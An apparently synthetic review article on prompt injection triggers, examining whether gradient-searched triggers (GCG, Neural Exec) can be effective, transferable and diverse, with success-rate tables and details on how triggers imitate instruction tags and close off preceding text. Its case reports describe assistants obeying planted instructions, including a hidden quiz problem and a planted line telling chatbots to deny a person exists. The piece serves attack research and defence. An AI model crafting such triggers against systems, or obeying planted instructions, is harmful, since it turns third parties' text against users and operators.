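# Can adversarial prompt triggers be effective, transferable and diverse at once?

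## Prompt injection triggers and the three properties in question

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment (a token) after another. The attacker has no authority over the software and doesn't need to break into it. They only need to write an instruction into something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the instruction. The term dates from 2022. Many systems now run as agents, which browse, send mail and execute code on a user's behalf, so an injected instruction can cause an action as well as a misleading answer.

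A prompt injection can be harmless. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about garden birds, where the page's owner has added, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any AI reader to end its summary with a chirp. The user gets a sound summary with a chirp at the end. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, from Help Net Security, reports that Google's researchers found a real instruction to "tweet like a bird", along with others meant to steal access keys or delete a user's files. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers searched stored copies of public websites for known injection patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to discard false matches. There were many false matches because, Google found, most of the matching text came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

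### Payload and trigger, direct and indirect

The request for a chirp is the payload, the instruction the attacker wants the model to carry out. The trigger is the text around the payload that makes the model treat it as an instruction rather than as part of the page. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) formalised this division in *Neural Exec*. They observe that handwritten triggers usually begin with blank lines or a row of separator characters, to detach what follows from the surrounding document, and then tell the model in plain language to drop its current task. Neural Exec uses automated search to find strings that go before and after the payload, and these look very unlike handwritten triggers. The division is useful because a trigger can be reused with different payloads. An attacker with a good trigger can replace the chirp with a request to forward the user's mail, and a tester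 can compare triggers by keeping the payloads fixed.

Some payloads need hardly any trigger. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF file. The printed page had five numbered problems, and a sixth existed only in the file's machine-readable text. Both assistants solved the sixth problem, but neither did so when given a control version without the hidden text. Codex solved it despite writing that it was treating embedded notes to AI readers as content and not as instructions. The file also contained other planted instructions, including a request to identify the solver's provider and version, which neither assistant visibly obeyed. Presumably the extra problem looked like part of the assignment. Howard ran each assistant only once per version of the quiz, so the case yields no failure rate, but it illustrates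 that success depends on the payload as well as the trigger, and that a fair test of a trigger has to vary the payloads.

Injection is direct when the attacker types into the model's input, and indirect when the attacker plants text in a resource that the model later reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and showed that text invisible to a person viewing a page in Microsoft's Edge browser still affected the Bing Chat assistant in the sidebar. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that indirect injection often harms the system's own user, who may only have asked for a summary. Pasquini and colleagues designed their triggers for indirect injection, but report that they are as effective when the attacker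 types them in.

### Why a model follows planted text

A model receives instructions and data through the same input. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) defines the prompt *p* as the instruction concatenated with the data, and the response as a function of that prompt, *f*(*p*). In the birds example, the user's request and the whole web page, including the hidden line, reach the model as one string.

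Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries stop this because the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent defence, because they only predict the next token and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to genuine instructions, or mark the data as data, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate the two.

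Developers do mark the string, using software that inserts role tags to attribute each stretch of text to the system's operator, the user, the model itself or an outside tool. The model is supposed to obey users but only read what tools return. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the effect of these tags in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical snippets of neutral web text in each tag and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a token. Because the text was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI (anyone can download its parameters), and found that style outweighed the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with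 every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text.

The same confusion correlates with the success of ordinary injections. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. This correlation does not show that the misattribution causes the obedience, since a cue that makes text sound like a user might raise compliance in some other way. But it suggests that many triggers may work by supplying cues that the payload comes from someone entitled to give orders.

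### Success on one model, on many prompts, on many models

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the model carries out the payload. A test case consists of a task for the model, a payload, and a place in the data for the attacker's text. For agents, a program can often do the scoring. In *AUTOPI*, for example, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested their automated attacker using the benchmark's own checker, which detects whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a success. The ideal Neural Exec trigger makes the model respond as if it had received only the payload and ignore the original task. Howard's assistants completed the original task as well as the hidden one, which also counts as a success under the plain definition of ASR.

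Researchers also report ASR@k, which allows *k* attempts per case and counts the case as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, ten attempts would succeed in about 40% of cases, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Real attackers can also use the model's reply to revise a failed attempt. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed, and Damianakis and Psounis report success as a function of that number.

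The source model is the model on which a trigger was found, and a held-out model is one that played no part in finding it. Effectiveness is ASR on the source model. Transfer is the success of the unchanged trigger on held-out models. Universality is the success of one trigger across many prompts and payloads on the same model; Pasquini and colleagues call a trigger universal if it works for every prompt and every payload in a stated range. Papers sometimes treat universality and transfer as the same property. The invented results below, for one trigger found on model A, show why they should be kept separate.

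| Task, and planted payload | Model A (source) | Model B (held-out) | Model C (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news page; end with a chirp | success | failure | failure |
| Translate a recipe; reply in capitals | success | success | failure |
| Classify a review; name a colour | success | failure | failure |
| Answer from a manual; add a rhyme | success | failure | failure |
| **ASR** | **100%** | **25%** | **0%** |

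The column for model A shows the trigger's universality, which is perfect over these four cases. The columns for B and C show its transfer, which is poor, with an average ASR of 12.5%. A different trigger that worked only on the news page, but on all three models, would have an ASR of 25% on each. It would be a quarter as effective on the source model and far from universal, but twice as effective on the held-out models.

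Transfer matters most to an attacker who cannot inspect the target model. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how a small change to the trigger would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the range between these "grey-box". Many commercial models are closed, so an outsider must either query the target directly, as AUTOPI does, or find a trigger on an open-weight model and hope that it also works on the target.

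### The question about sets

Effectiveness, transfer and universality each describe a single trigger, while diversity is the degree to which the triggers in a set differ from one another. They may differ in wording or in technique, which is the way a trigger overrides the task. For example, one trigger might imitate the user, and another might pretend that the task is already complete. Whether triggers can be effective, transferable and diverse at once is therefore a question about a set of triggers.

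Choose a group of held-out models, a number of triggers *n* (at least two), a success rate τ and a distance δ. Is there a set of *n* triggers such that

- ASR(*t*, *m*) ≥ τ for every trigger *t* in the set and every held-out model *m*, and
- *d*(*t*, *t*′) ≥ δ for every pair of different triggers *t* and *t*′ in the set?

Here *d* is some measure of the distance between two triggers. We can also require each trigger to reach τ on its source model, which makes effectiveness explicit. The answer must be yes for small enough τ and δ, so the important question is how high both can be at once, and for how large a set of triggers.

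Changing one character of a strong trigger produces a second string that probably works about as well, so the problem would be trivial if the diversity measure counted the two as different attacks. The first condition is stricter than the average that many experiments report, because it requires success on every held-out model. An average can be high even if the trigger never works on one of the models. The condition also requires each trigger to pass alone. Four triggers that each succeed on a different one of four prompts would together break the model every time, which might be enough for an attacker with four attempts, but each has an ASR of only 25%.

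A single set of triggers that meets the thresholds shows that all three properties can occur together, at least for those models and thresholds. If a search keeps returning similar triggers, the question remains open, because the search may have missed more diverse ones.

### Injection triggers and jailbreak suffixes

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from jailbreak suffixes, a related attack in which users add text to their own harmful requests to stop the model from refusing them. The suffix has to overcome the model's training to decline such requests. An injected request for a chirp is one the model would fulfil for its user, so the trigger only has to obscure the fact that someone else is asking. Searches for suffixes and triggers also tend to aim at different outputs. Many suffix searches optimise for a reply that opens with agreement, whereas Neural Exec optimises for the reply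 that the payload would have produced on its own.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking do overlap. Pasquini and colleagues adapted their search procedure from work on jailbreak suffixes, although they regard the two lines of research as orthogonal. Ye and colleagues used the same technique for both purposes. They forged text in the style of the target model's own reasoning, which concludes that the model should comply. On 313 harmful requests from a user, bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time against six OpenAI models. The forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and between 17% and 52% on the others. When the researchers planted forgeries in a web page to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 56–70% of the time, compared with 0–2% for an ordinary injection on every model but one. Paraphrasing the jailbreak forgeries to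 remove the style but keep the argument cut average success from 61% to 10%. These were models of late 2025, and Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models can now mostly resist the attack.

So jailbreaks and prompt injections may have a common cause, at least when the attack imitates a trusted source. But that possibility does not justify treating jailbreak results as injection results. If a jailbreak suffix transfers to five models, those models share a weakness in how they refuse, but they may not share a weakness in distinguishing a user from a web page. A transfer figure therefore means little unless we know which attack it measures.

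### Who needs the answer

Red teamers, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, need triggers that are transferable and diverse as well as effective. Transferability matters because owners often replace their models, and a finding that holds only for the tested model may not apply to the next one. Diversity matters because an attacker needs just one technique that works, so a tester who has tried only a few may rate a model as safer than it is. Attack success rate (ASR) does not measure this diversity. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, in which a search that only exploited known successes had a higher ASR than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

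Defenders need varied attacks for adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Training on too narrow a set can make the model more vulnerable to other attacks. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, researchers added machine-generated injections to the training data, but the injections clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an attack family absent from training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The increase is not large and comes from a single experiment. Defenders also care about transfer, because the model they are about to train is different from the one used to find the attacks.

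## How gradient search finds a trigger, and the trade-off it first showed

People who write triggers by hand have to guess which words will work. A program can start from any string and improve it step by step, as long as it can measure whether each change helped. An open-weight model makes this possible because anyone running it can compute the probability it assigns to any output. The program calculates the probability of the attacker's chosen output given the current trigger, then changes the trigger to raise that probability.

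### Universal triggers before chatbots

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used this method to search for universal adversarial triggers, which they defined as sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. Most of the models they attacked did a single task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. One three-word trigger cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had barred the search from using words that express sentiment, so the trigger was not simply an insult to the film.

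The search minimises an average:

E*ₜ* [ *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(trigger + *t*)) ]

Here *t* is an input, *f* is the model, and *ỹ* is the output the attacker wants. The loss *L* falls as the model gives *ỹ* a higher probability, and E*ₜ* is the average over inputs. Averaging makes the trigger universal. A word that helps on one review but hurts on ten others raises the average loss, so the search drops it.

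This average covers many inputs but only one model, and Wallace and colleagues found that the triggers partly overfitted that model. They attacked BiDAF, a model that answers questions by picking a phrase from a paragraph, with triggers that made it pick a planted phrase. They then tried the same triggers on three other question-answering models. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on BiDAF but only 14% on average on the others. When they searched on two copies of BiDAF at once, trained from different random seeds, the new trigger transferred better but was less effective on BiDAF. It succeeded 23% of the time on average on the other models and 34.4% on BiDAF. Transfer also improved for "where" questions, but it hardly changed for "when" questions, and for "why" questions the search returned the same trigger as before.

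The researchers also tried deleting tokens from finished triggers. Every deletion lowered the success rate on BiDAF, but some raised it on one of the other models, in one case from 49.7% to 72.9%. They chose these deletions by querying that other model, so 72.9% isn't a transfer rate in the sense used here. Still, the experiment shows that a search can add tokens that help on the source model but lower the success rate on another.

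When Wallace and colleagues restarted the search from different random strings, each run ended with a similar loss. They concluded that multiple effective triggers exist, which hinted that triggers could also be diverse.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. Its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for jailbreak suffixes. Most later work on searched triggers builds on GCG or uses it as a comparison.

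The first thing to settle is what the search should aim for. A harmful request has many possible answers, so it makes little sense to aim for one full answer word for word. Zou and colleagues aimed only for the opening, a sentence in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. They reasoned that a model that has begun by agreeing will usually carry on. If *x* is the input including the suffix, and *y* is the wanted opening, the loss is

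*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

A loss of 2.0 means the model has about a 14% chance (*e*⁻²) of producing the opening, and a loss of 0.1 means it has about a 90% chance.

The difficulty is that text can't change gradually. In an image, an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but there is nothing halfway between two words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a suffix of 20 tokens has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and testing each one means running the model again. GCG uses the gradient to decide which swaps are worth testing. The gradient is a set of slopes, which the computer obtains by working backwards through the model, and it shows how the loss would respond to a small change at each position in the suffix. The search repeats four steps:

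1. Calculate the loss for the current suffix, and its gradient at every position.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would change the loss, and shortlist the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Pick a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, and run the model on each to find its true loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, and start again.

The third step is necessary because the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. As an invented example, suppose the current loss is 2.0 and the gradient predicts that swap A will lower it by 0.9 and swap B by 0.6. When the program runs the model on both, the loss is 2.3 with A and 1.6 with B. It keeps B, which raises the probability of the wanted opening from 14% to 20%.

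Small details of the search matter a lot. The main difference between GCG and an older method, AutoPrompt, is that AutoPrompt chooses one position first and tests replacements only there, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, a single GCG suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests, compared with 35% for a single AutoPrompt suffix.

Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 requests to find a suffix that works on many requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed the losses over several models so that the suffix would work on many models. They optimised the suffixes on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, and in one run also on Guanaco, a second model family, then tested them on closed models.

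The best results were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked. The single suffix optimised on both families reached 47.4%, 29.1% and 1.8%. So on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, much of the success came from having several suffixes that failed on different requests. As Zou and colleagues point out, this is a benefit of diversity, but it also means that the best figures measure how well a set of suffixes transfers, not how well any one of them does. Later work has found less transfer, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as still weak in current versions of GCG.

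Zou and colleagues also tracked transfer during the search. In the first half of one run, the loss on the source models fell steeply and success on the closed models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on the closed models began to fall. This pattern suggests overfitting, in which a solution fits peculiarities of the cases used to find it. In some cases, stopping the search earlier could improve transfer.

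A low loss doesn't guarantee success even on the source model, because the loss covers only the opening of the reply. *The Resurgence of GCG* scored the same kind of attack in two ways, by checking the opening words and by having another language model judge the whole reply. Checking the opening words consistently gave higher success rates.

### What Neural Exec optimises

Pasquini and colleagues based Neural Exec on GCG but changed the target, because no single opening sentence suits every payload. They record the model's response to the payload alone, and the search maximises the average probability of that response when the payload is buried in a document:

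E [ *P*( *R*(*a*) | *p*(*g* ← *t*(*a*)) ) ]

where *a* is a payload, *t*(*a*) is the payload with the trigger wrapped around it, *g* is a passage of ordinary text, the arrow means that the attack is inserted into that passage, *p* is the prompt that contains the passage, and *R*(*a*) is the recorded response. If the payload asks for a chirp, *R*(*a*) is the chirp that the model gives when a user asks for one directly.

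The average covers payloads, prompts and passages. Pasquini and colleagues built the prompts from interchangeable parts, which gave about a million combinations. The prompts covered tasks such as summarising, translating, answering questions and documenting code. The payloads came from a public collection of about 50,000 instructions, whereas earlier work on triggers used two to five. At each step, the program put the attack at a random place in a randomly chosen passage so that the trigger couldn't depend on its surroundings.

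The search gives more weight to the first tokens of the response. It scores each token as if all the earlier ones were correct, but in real use the model continues from whatever it has written, so an early error can cause errors in everything after it.

Otherwise the procedure largely follows GCG. It ends when the loss stops improving on 100 separate prompts and payloads, usually after 150 to 250 rounds. This check protects against overfitting to particular prompts but not to the model, because the separate cases run on the same model.

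The researchers also restricted which triggers the search could return, for example by ruling out line breaks. Many applications cut documents into chunks and pass only the relevant ones to the model. They tend to cut at line breaks, which would separate a trigger from its payload. In a simulation with chunks of 500 characters, a common default, the complete attack reached the model about 80% of the time. Handwritten triggers, which often rely on line breaks, did worse.

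In the same month, *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presented another version of GCG for prompt injection. At each step, the search also uses the previous step's gradient, which makes it less erratic. After training on only five examples, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time on average against Llama-2-7B-Chat, across seven kinds of task. However, it optimises the whole injected string for a particular response, so each new goal needs a new search, unlike with Neural Exec.

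### Two starting points

Gradient search improves an existing string, so it needs one to start from. Pasquini and colleagues tried starting from random tokens and from a human-written trigger. Their comparison of the two is the original evidence for a trade-off among effectiveness, transfer and diversity in injection triggers.

The search used four open-weight source models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat3.5. For each model, it produced one trigger from each starting point. Each trigger was tested on 100 combinations of prompt and payload that the search had not used. Twelve handwritten triggers from earlier papers and blog posts served as a comparison on the same cases. A language model judged whether each response carried out the payload, and a response that also carried out the original task still counted as a success.

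The triggers from random starts succeeded 91% of the time on average. On every model, they were at least twice as effective as the best handwritten trigger. The improvement was largest, at 500%, on OpenChat3.5, which resisted handwritten triggers unusually well.

For the handwritten start, the researchers used the trigger with the best average result of the 12, an instruction to ignore what came before. The search reworded the instruction and added fragments of code and punctuation, but the resulting triggers were still recognisable versions of it. They were slightly less effective than the triggers from random starts.

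When Pasquini and colleagues tried the two triggers made for OpenChat3.5 on the other three open-weight models, the ranking of the two triggers reversed. The trigger from the random start did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three models. The one from the handwritten start beat the handwritten baselines by 170%.

| | Random start | Handwritten start |
|---|---|---|
| **Success on the source model** | 91% on average | slightly lower |
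| **Success on three other open models** (OpenChat3.5 triggers only) | below the best baseline on two of the three | 170% above the baselines |
| **Form** | unlike known attacks | a reworded known attack |
| **Range of triggers** | wide | narrower |

The last row is about diversity. Pasquini and colleagues ran the search twice for Mistral-7B, changing only the random seed, which also determined the starting string. The two triggers were equally effective but shared only 5% of their tokens. By changing the trigger's length and how much of it came before the payload, they found two more that were just as effective and looked different again. They concluded that there is probably a large and varied pool of working triggers. A handwritten start confines the search to one part of this pool and gives the triggers a predictable form, which makes them easier to detect.

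Each starting point produced triggers with two of the three properties. Random starting points produced effective, diverse triggers that transferred poorly. The handwritten one produced effective triggers that transferred better but resembled each other and a known attack.

### How far the evidence supports a trade-off

The evidence that these triggers are effective is solid for the models of the time. It is less certain that starting the search from handwritten text lowers the success rate. With 100 test cases, a success rate near 91% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a slight difference on one model could be chance.

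The transfer result rests on much less evidence. It compares two triggers, both made for OpenChat3.5, and a single trigger is an unreliable guide to the method that produced it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG with the same settings to make 1,200 suffixes on one small model, each optimised for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. The suffixes varied in how many requests they worked on. If triggers vary as much in how well they transfer, another pair from OpenChat3.5 could have given a different result. The choice of source model may also matter, since handwritten triggers worked least on OpenChat3.5.

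The 170% is also a relative figure. If the baselines succeeded 20% of the time, a trigger that beat them by 170% would succeed only 54% of the time. The appendix that reports this result also mislabels a picture of the random-start trigger as the handwritten-start one. This is presumably a slip, but it matters because the whole comparison depends on two strings.

The two searches may also have differed in another way. Pasquini and colleagues can add a term to the score that favours triggers that barely change the apparent topic of the surrounding passage, so that applications still retrieve it. They switched this term off for the handwritten start because it tended to erase the starting text. If it was on for the random starts, it could account for some of the difference in transfer.

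Other results in the same paper, however, suggest that triggers can transfer between models. The researchers put a trigger optimised for Mixtral-8x7B on Pasquini's personal web page, with a payload telling the assistant to convince users that he did not exist. They then asked HuggingChat, a public service offering several chatbots, who he was. The attack worked with Mixtral, and they report that it also worked with all the other chat models on the service, including Llama-2-70B and OpenChat3.5. The trigger had the same length and layout as the ones from random starts, so it was probably one of them. The test used one payload and one question and gives no success rate, but its success on every model they tried makes it unlikely that the trigger was useless outside Mixtral.

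They also found that random-start triggers still work after a model is fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose. A trigger made for Mistral-7B remained more effective than the best handwritten trigger on five fine-tuned versions of that model, though its success varied between versions. A trigger can therefore transfer to models derived from the one it was made for, even if it fails on unrelated models.

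The most informative counter-evidence is a trigger that the researchers wrote themselves after studying what the search had produced. Although the optimised triggers shared few tokens, certain patterns kept recurring. Many contained pieces of code that normally close something, such as the end of a comment or a run of closing brackets, as if to finish off the preceding text. Those for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B all contained imitations of the tag that marks the start of an instruction in those models. The search could not use the real tag, because the researchers had forbidden it, so it found near-copies. (Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh role tags may explain why near-copies work.)

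Pasquini and colleagues combined the closing patterns with wording from the handwritten-start trigger for OpenChat3.5. The combined trigger outperformed the 12 baselines on all five models they tried, and its success rate on GPT-4 was about five times that of earlier handwritten triggers. GPT-4 is the only held-out model among the five, since the patterns came from searches on the other four. They left out the imitation tag because different models use different tags. When they added an imitation of the Mistral tag, the trigger became about as effective as the optimised triggers on Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

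This suggests that an optimised trigger contains two kinds of material: patterns that affect many models, and tokens that happen to suit the source model. This explanation fits both Wallace and colleagues' deletion experiment and the decline in transfer when GCG runs for too long. If it is right, poor transfer comes from what the search adds late, and one could avoid it by keeping the shared patterns and discarding the rest, without having to start from a known attack.

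However, the same patterns weaken the claim about diversity, because Pasquini and colleagues measured only the overlap in tokens. Two triggers that share 5% of their tokens are worded very differently, but if both close off the preceding text and then imitate an instruction tag, they use the same technique, and a defence against that technique might stop both.

They also did not measure how much a handwritten start reduces diversity. They started from a single handwritten trigger, so the similarity of the results is unsurprising. To get a varied set, someone could start one search from each of the 12 baselines, or from 12 triggers that use different techniques. Each result would still have a predictable form, but the set might be diverse. They did not run this experiment, which would be the most direct test of whether a single set can be effective, transferable and diverse.

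### Later models

The four source models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Later research has tested gradient search on newer models but has not repeated the comparison between starting points.

The most thorough test of transfer comes from Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They attacked agents that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email. Following Neural Exec, they put tokens found by search both before and after the payload. In a small trial, this succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when all the tokens came before it and 3% when they all came after it.

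The researchers ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and then tried the triggers unchanged on seven other models. Each trigger came from a search on either one case or 18 cases at once. For the transfer test, the researchers kept only triggers that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the figures exclude failed searches.

| Model | ASR, searched on one case | ASR, searched on 18 cases |
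|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the triggers kept much of their effect even on a model many times larger, but outside it they almost always failed. This agrees with what Pasquini and colleagues found for fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. The two columns also show the trade-off that Wallace and colleagues saw in 2019. Triggers found by searching on one case were more effective on the source model, while those found by searching on many cases did better on each of the larger Qwen models and on Gemini.

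Hofer and colleagues used only one source model, and they note that searching on several at once might improve transfer between families. Their experiment doesn't cover handwritten starts, but it confirms that triggers found by a plain search on one small model have little effect on the leading closed models of 2025.

They also tested whether the gradient helps at all by rerunning GCG on two of the four kinds of task, with candidate swaps picked at random and everything else unchanged. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. On these tasks, then, GCG's success came from trying candidates and keeping the best, and the gradient added nothing measurable. They suggest that the loss for agents may be too irregular for local slopes to be a good guide. Zou and colleagues developed GCG in a different setting.

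The search is also slow. On one high-end GPU, a run on a single case took about 1.5 hours and a run over 18 cases took about 22 hours. A method in which one language model writes and revises triggers for another took 2.4 hours for the same 18 cases, and its success rate on Qwen3-4B was 45.2%, compared with 24.1% for gradient search.

If the search doesn't need a gradient, an attacker may be able to use a closed model that returns only a score. The attack in *Fun-tuning* (2025) scored candidate triggers with the training losses that Google's fine-tuning service returned to customers. It succeeded 63.5% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 82.0% against Gemini 1.0 Pro. These rates measure effectiveness, not transfer, but they show that a closed model can serve as the source model if its provider reveals enough about it.

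More recently, RSAC's *Rotten Apples* reported that an attack that included a Neural Exec trigger worked in 76% of 100 tests on the language model built into Apple's devices. Apple has since addressed the weakness. RSAC does not say on which model it found the trigger.

Attacks in ordinary language can transfer much better than the strings in Hofer and colleagues' test. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models on an average of 82.5% of the same tasks, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that succeed on a model that is hard to attack may therefore be more likely to transfer than those that succeed on an easy one.

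The newest evidence suggests that optimised triggers can also work on leading models if they rely on the right kind of cue. *SEAL* (2026) studies tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in the description of a tool that an agent can use. It compares triggers based on structural patterns in the text with triggers based on contradictions for the model to resolve, both optimised on small open-weight models. The pattern-based triggers remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, whichever small model they came from, while the contradiction-based triggers transferred less well.

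This is the reverse of what Hofer and colleagues found for GPT-5, and the attacks differ in too many ways to say exactly why. But it agrees with the results for the hand-assembled trigger in Neural Exec, which also relied on structure and also worked on models other than those it came from. In both cases the cues that transferred were general, and an attacker could express each in many different strings. A set of such strings might transfer well and share few tokens, yet still use a single technique.

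## Why a trigger works on other models or fails to

A search that runs on one model scores each candidate trigger only on that model. If two triggers lower the loss by the same amount, they get the same score, even if one exploits a weakness that many models share and the other exploits a weakness found only in the source model. This is the simplest explanation for poor transfer, and it suggests that a search must give up some effectiveness to find triggers that transfer better.

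### The argument for a trade-off

Suppose that a search has come down to two triggers, with these invented success rates:

| | Source model | Second model | Third model | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 95% | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| Trigger B | 85% | 60% | 60% | 68% |

Searching for the highest score on the source model alone yields trigger A, while searching for the highest mean score across all three models yields B, which scores 10 points lower than A on the source model and 40 points higher on each of the others. Because the second search uses the second and third models to select the trigger, they are no longer held out, and a fourth model is needed to measure transfer.

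The example assumes that the most effective trigger transfers badly, which selection alone doesn't guarantee. Divide a trigger's success into two parts:

success on the source model = *c* + *q*

success on another model = *c* + *r*

Here *c* comes from weaknesses that the models share, while *q* and *r* come from each model's quirks. A trigger that does unusually well on the source model probably does so partly because of *c*. If *c* and *q* varied equally and independently among candidates, a trigger 20 points above average on the source model would on average be 10 points above average on another. Searching harder would still improve transfer, but half as fast as it improved results on the source model.

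Transfer falls as effectiveness rises only if exploiting the source model's quirks competes with exploiting weaknesses that models share. The two might compete for space, because a trigger has a fixed number of tokens and a token that suits only the source model takes the place of one that would have worked more widely. That would explain why transfer declined in the second half of Zou and colleagues' run, and why Wallace and colleagues could sometimes raise a trigger's success on another model by deleting a token.

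How diverse a set of transferable triggers can be depends on how many weaknesses the models share. If they shared only three, and one technique exploited each, the set could contain at most three techniques, however many wordings it had. Adding triggers that exploit weaknesses the models don't share would make the set more diverse but less transferable.

The only purely logical step in this argument is that a score from a single model cannot separate *c* from *q*. The other premises are empirical. It is unknown whether models have quirks large enough to matter, whether a search has to sacrifice shared weaknesses to reach those quirks, how many shared weaknesses there are, and how many techniques exploit each one.

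### Suffixes that failed to transfer

The early evidence for quirks came from jailbreak suffixes. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) reran GCG on three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. They made three suffixes for each group, allowing up to 24 hours per search, and tested them on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much adding a suffix increased harmful answers, so complying with the bare request did not count as a success for the attack.

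The results depended on how developers had trained the target. The suffixes transferred to several models that developers had only fine-tuned to imitate example answers, including refusals. They hardly transferred to models trained with preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that people or other models rate more highly. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

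Searching directly on preference-optimised models didn't help. Suffixes made for Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Results also varied greatly between runs. Of three suffixes optimised on both Llama models together, two produced no harmful answers from either. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 that Zou and colleagues had reported, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They do not deny that transferable suffixes exist, but they claim that most GCG runs fail to find a good one and that a suffix from a given source usually fails on most other models.

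These failures are weaker evidence for quirks than they seem. When the researchers searched for suffixes on Llama2-13B-Chat itself, the suffixes raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. A suffix from another model was unlikely to do much better, even if the two models shared weaknesses. Much of the poor transfer may therefore reflect how hard the targets were to attack with GCG. The researchers also used the suffix from the step with the lowest loss, which is the wrong choice for transfer if late steps mostly fit the suffix to the source model.

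Another of their experiments shows how much the target's training matters. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama2-7B on the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat. The resulting model learned to refuse, answering only 0.2% of harmful requests on five benchmarks, but it did not gain Llama2-7B-Chat's resistance to suffixes, and GCG broke it within the first few steps.

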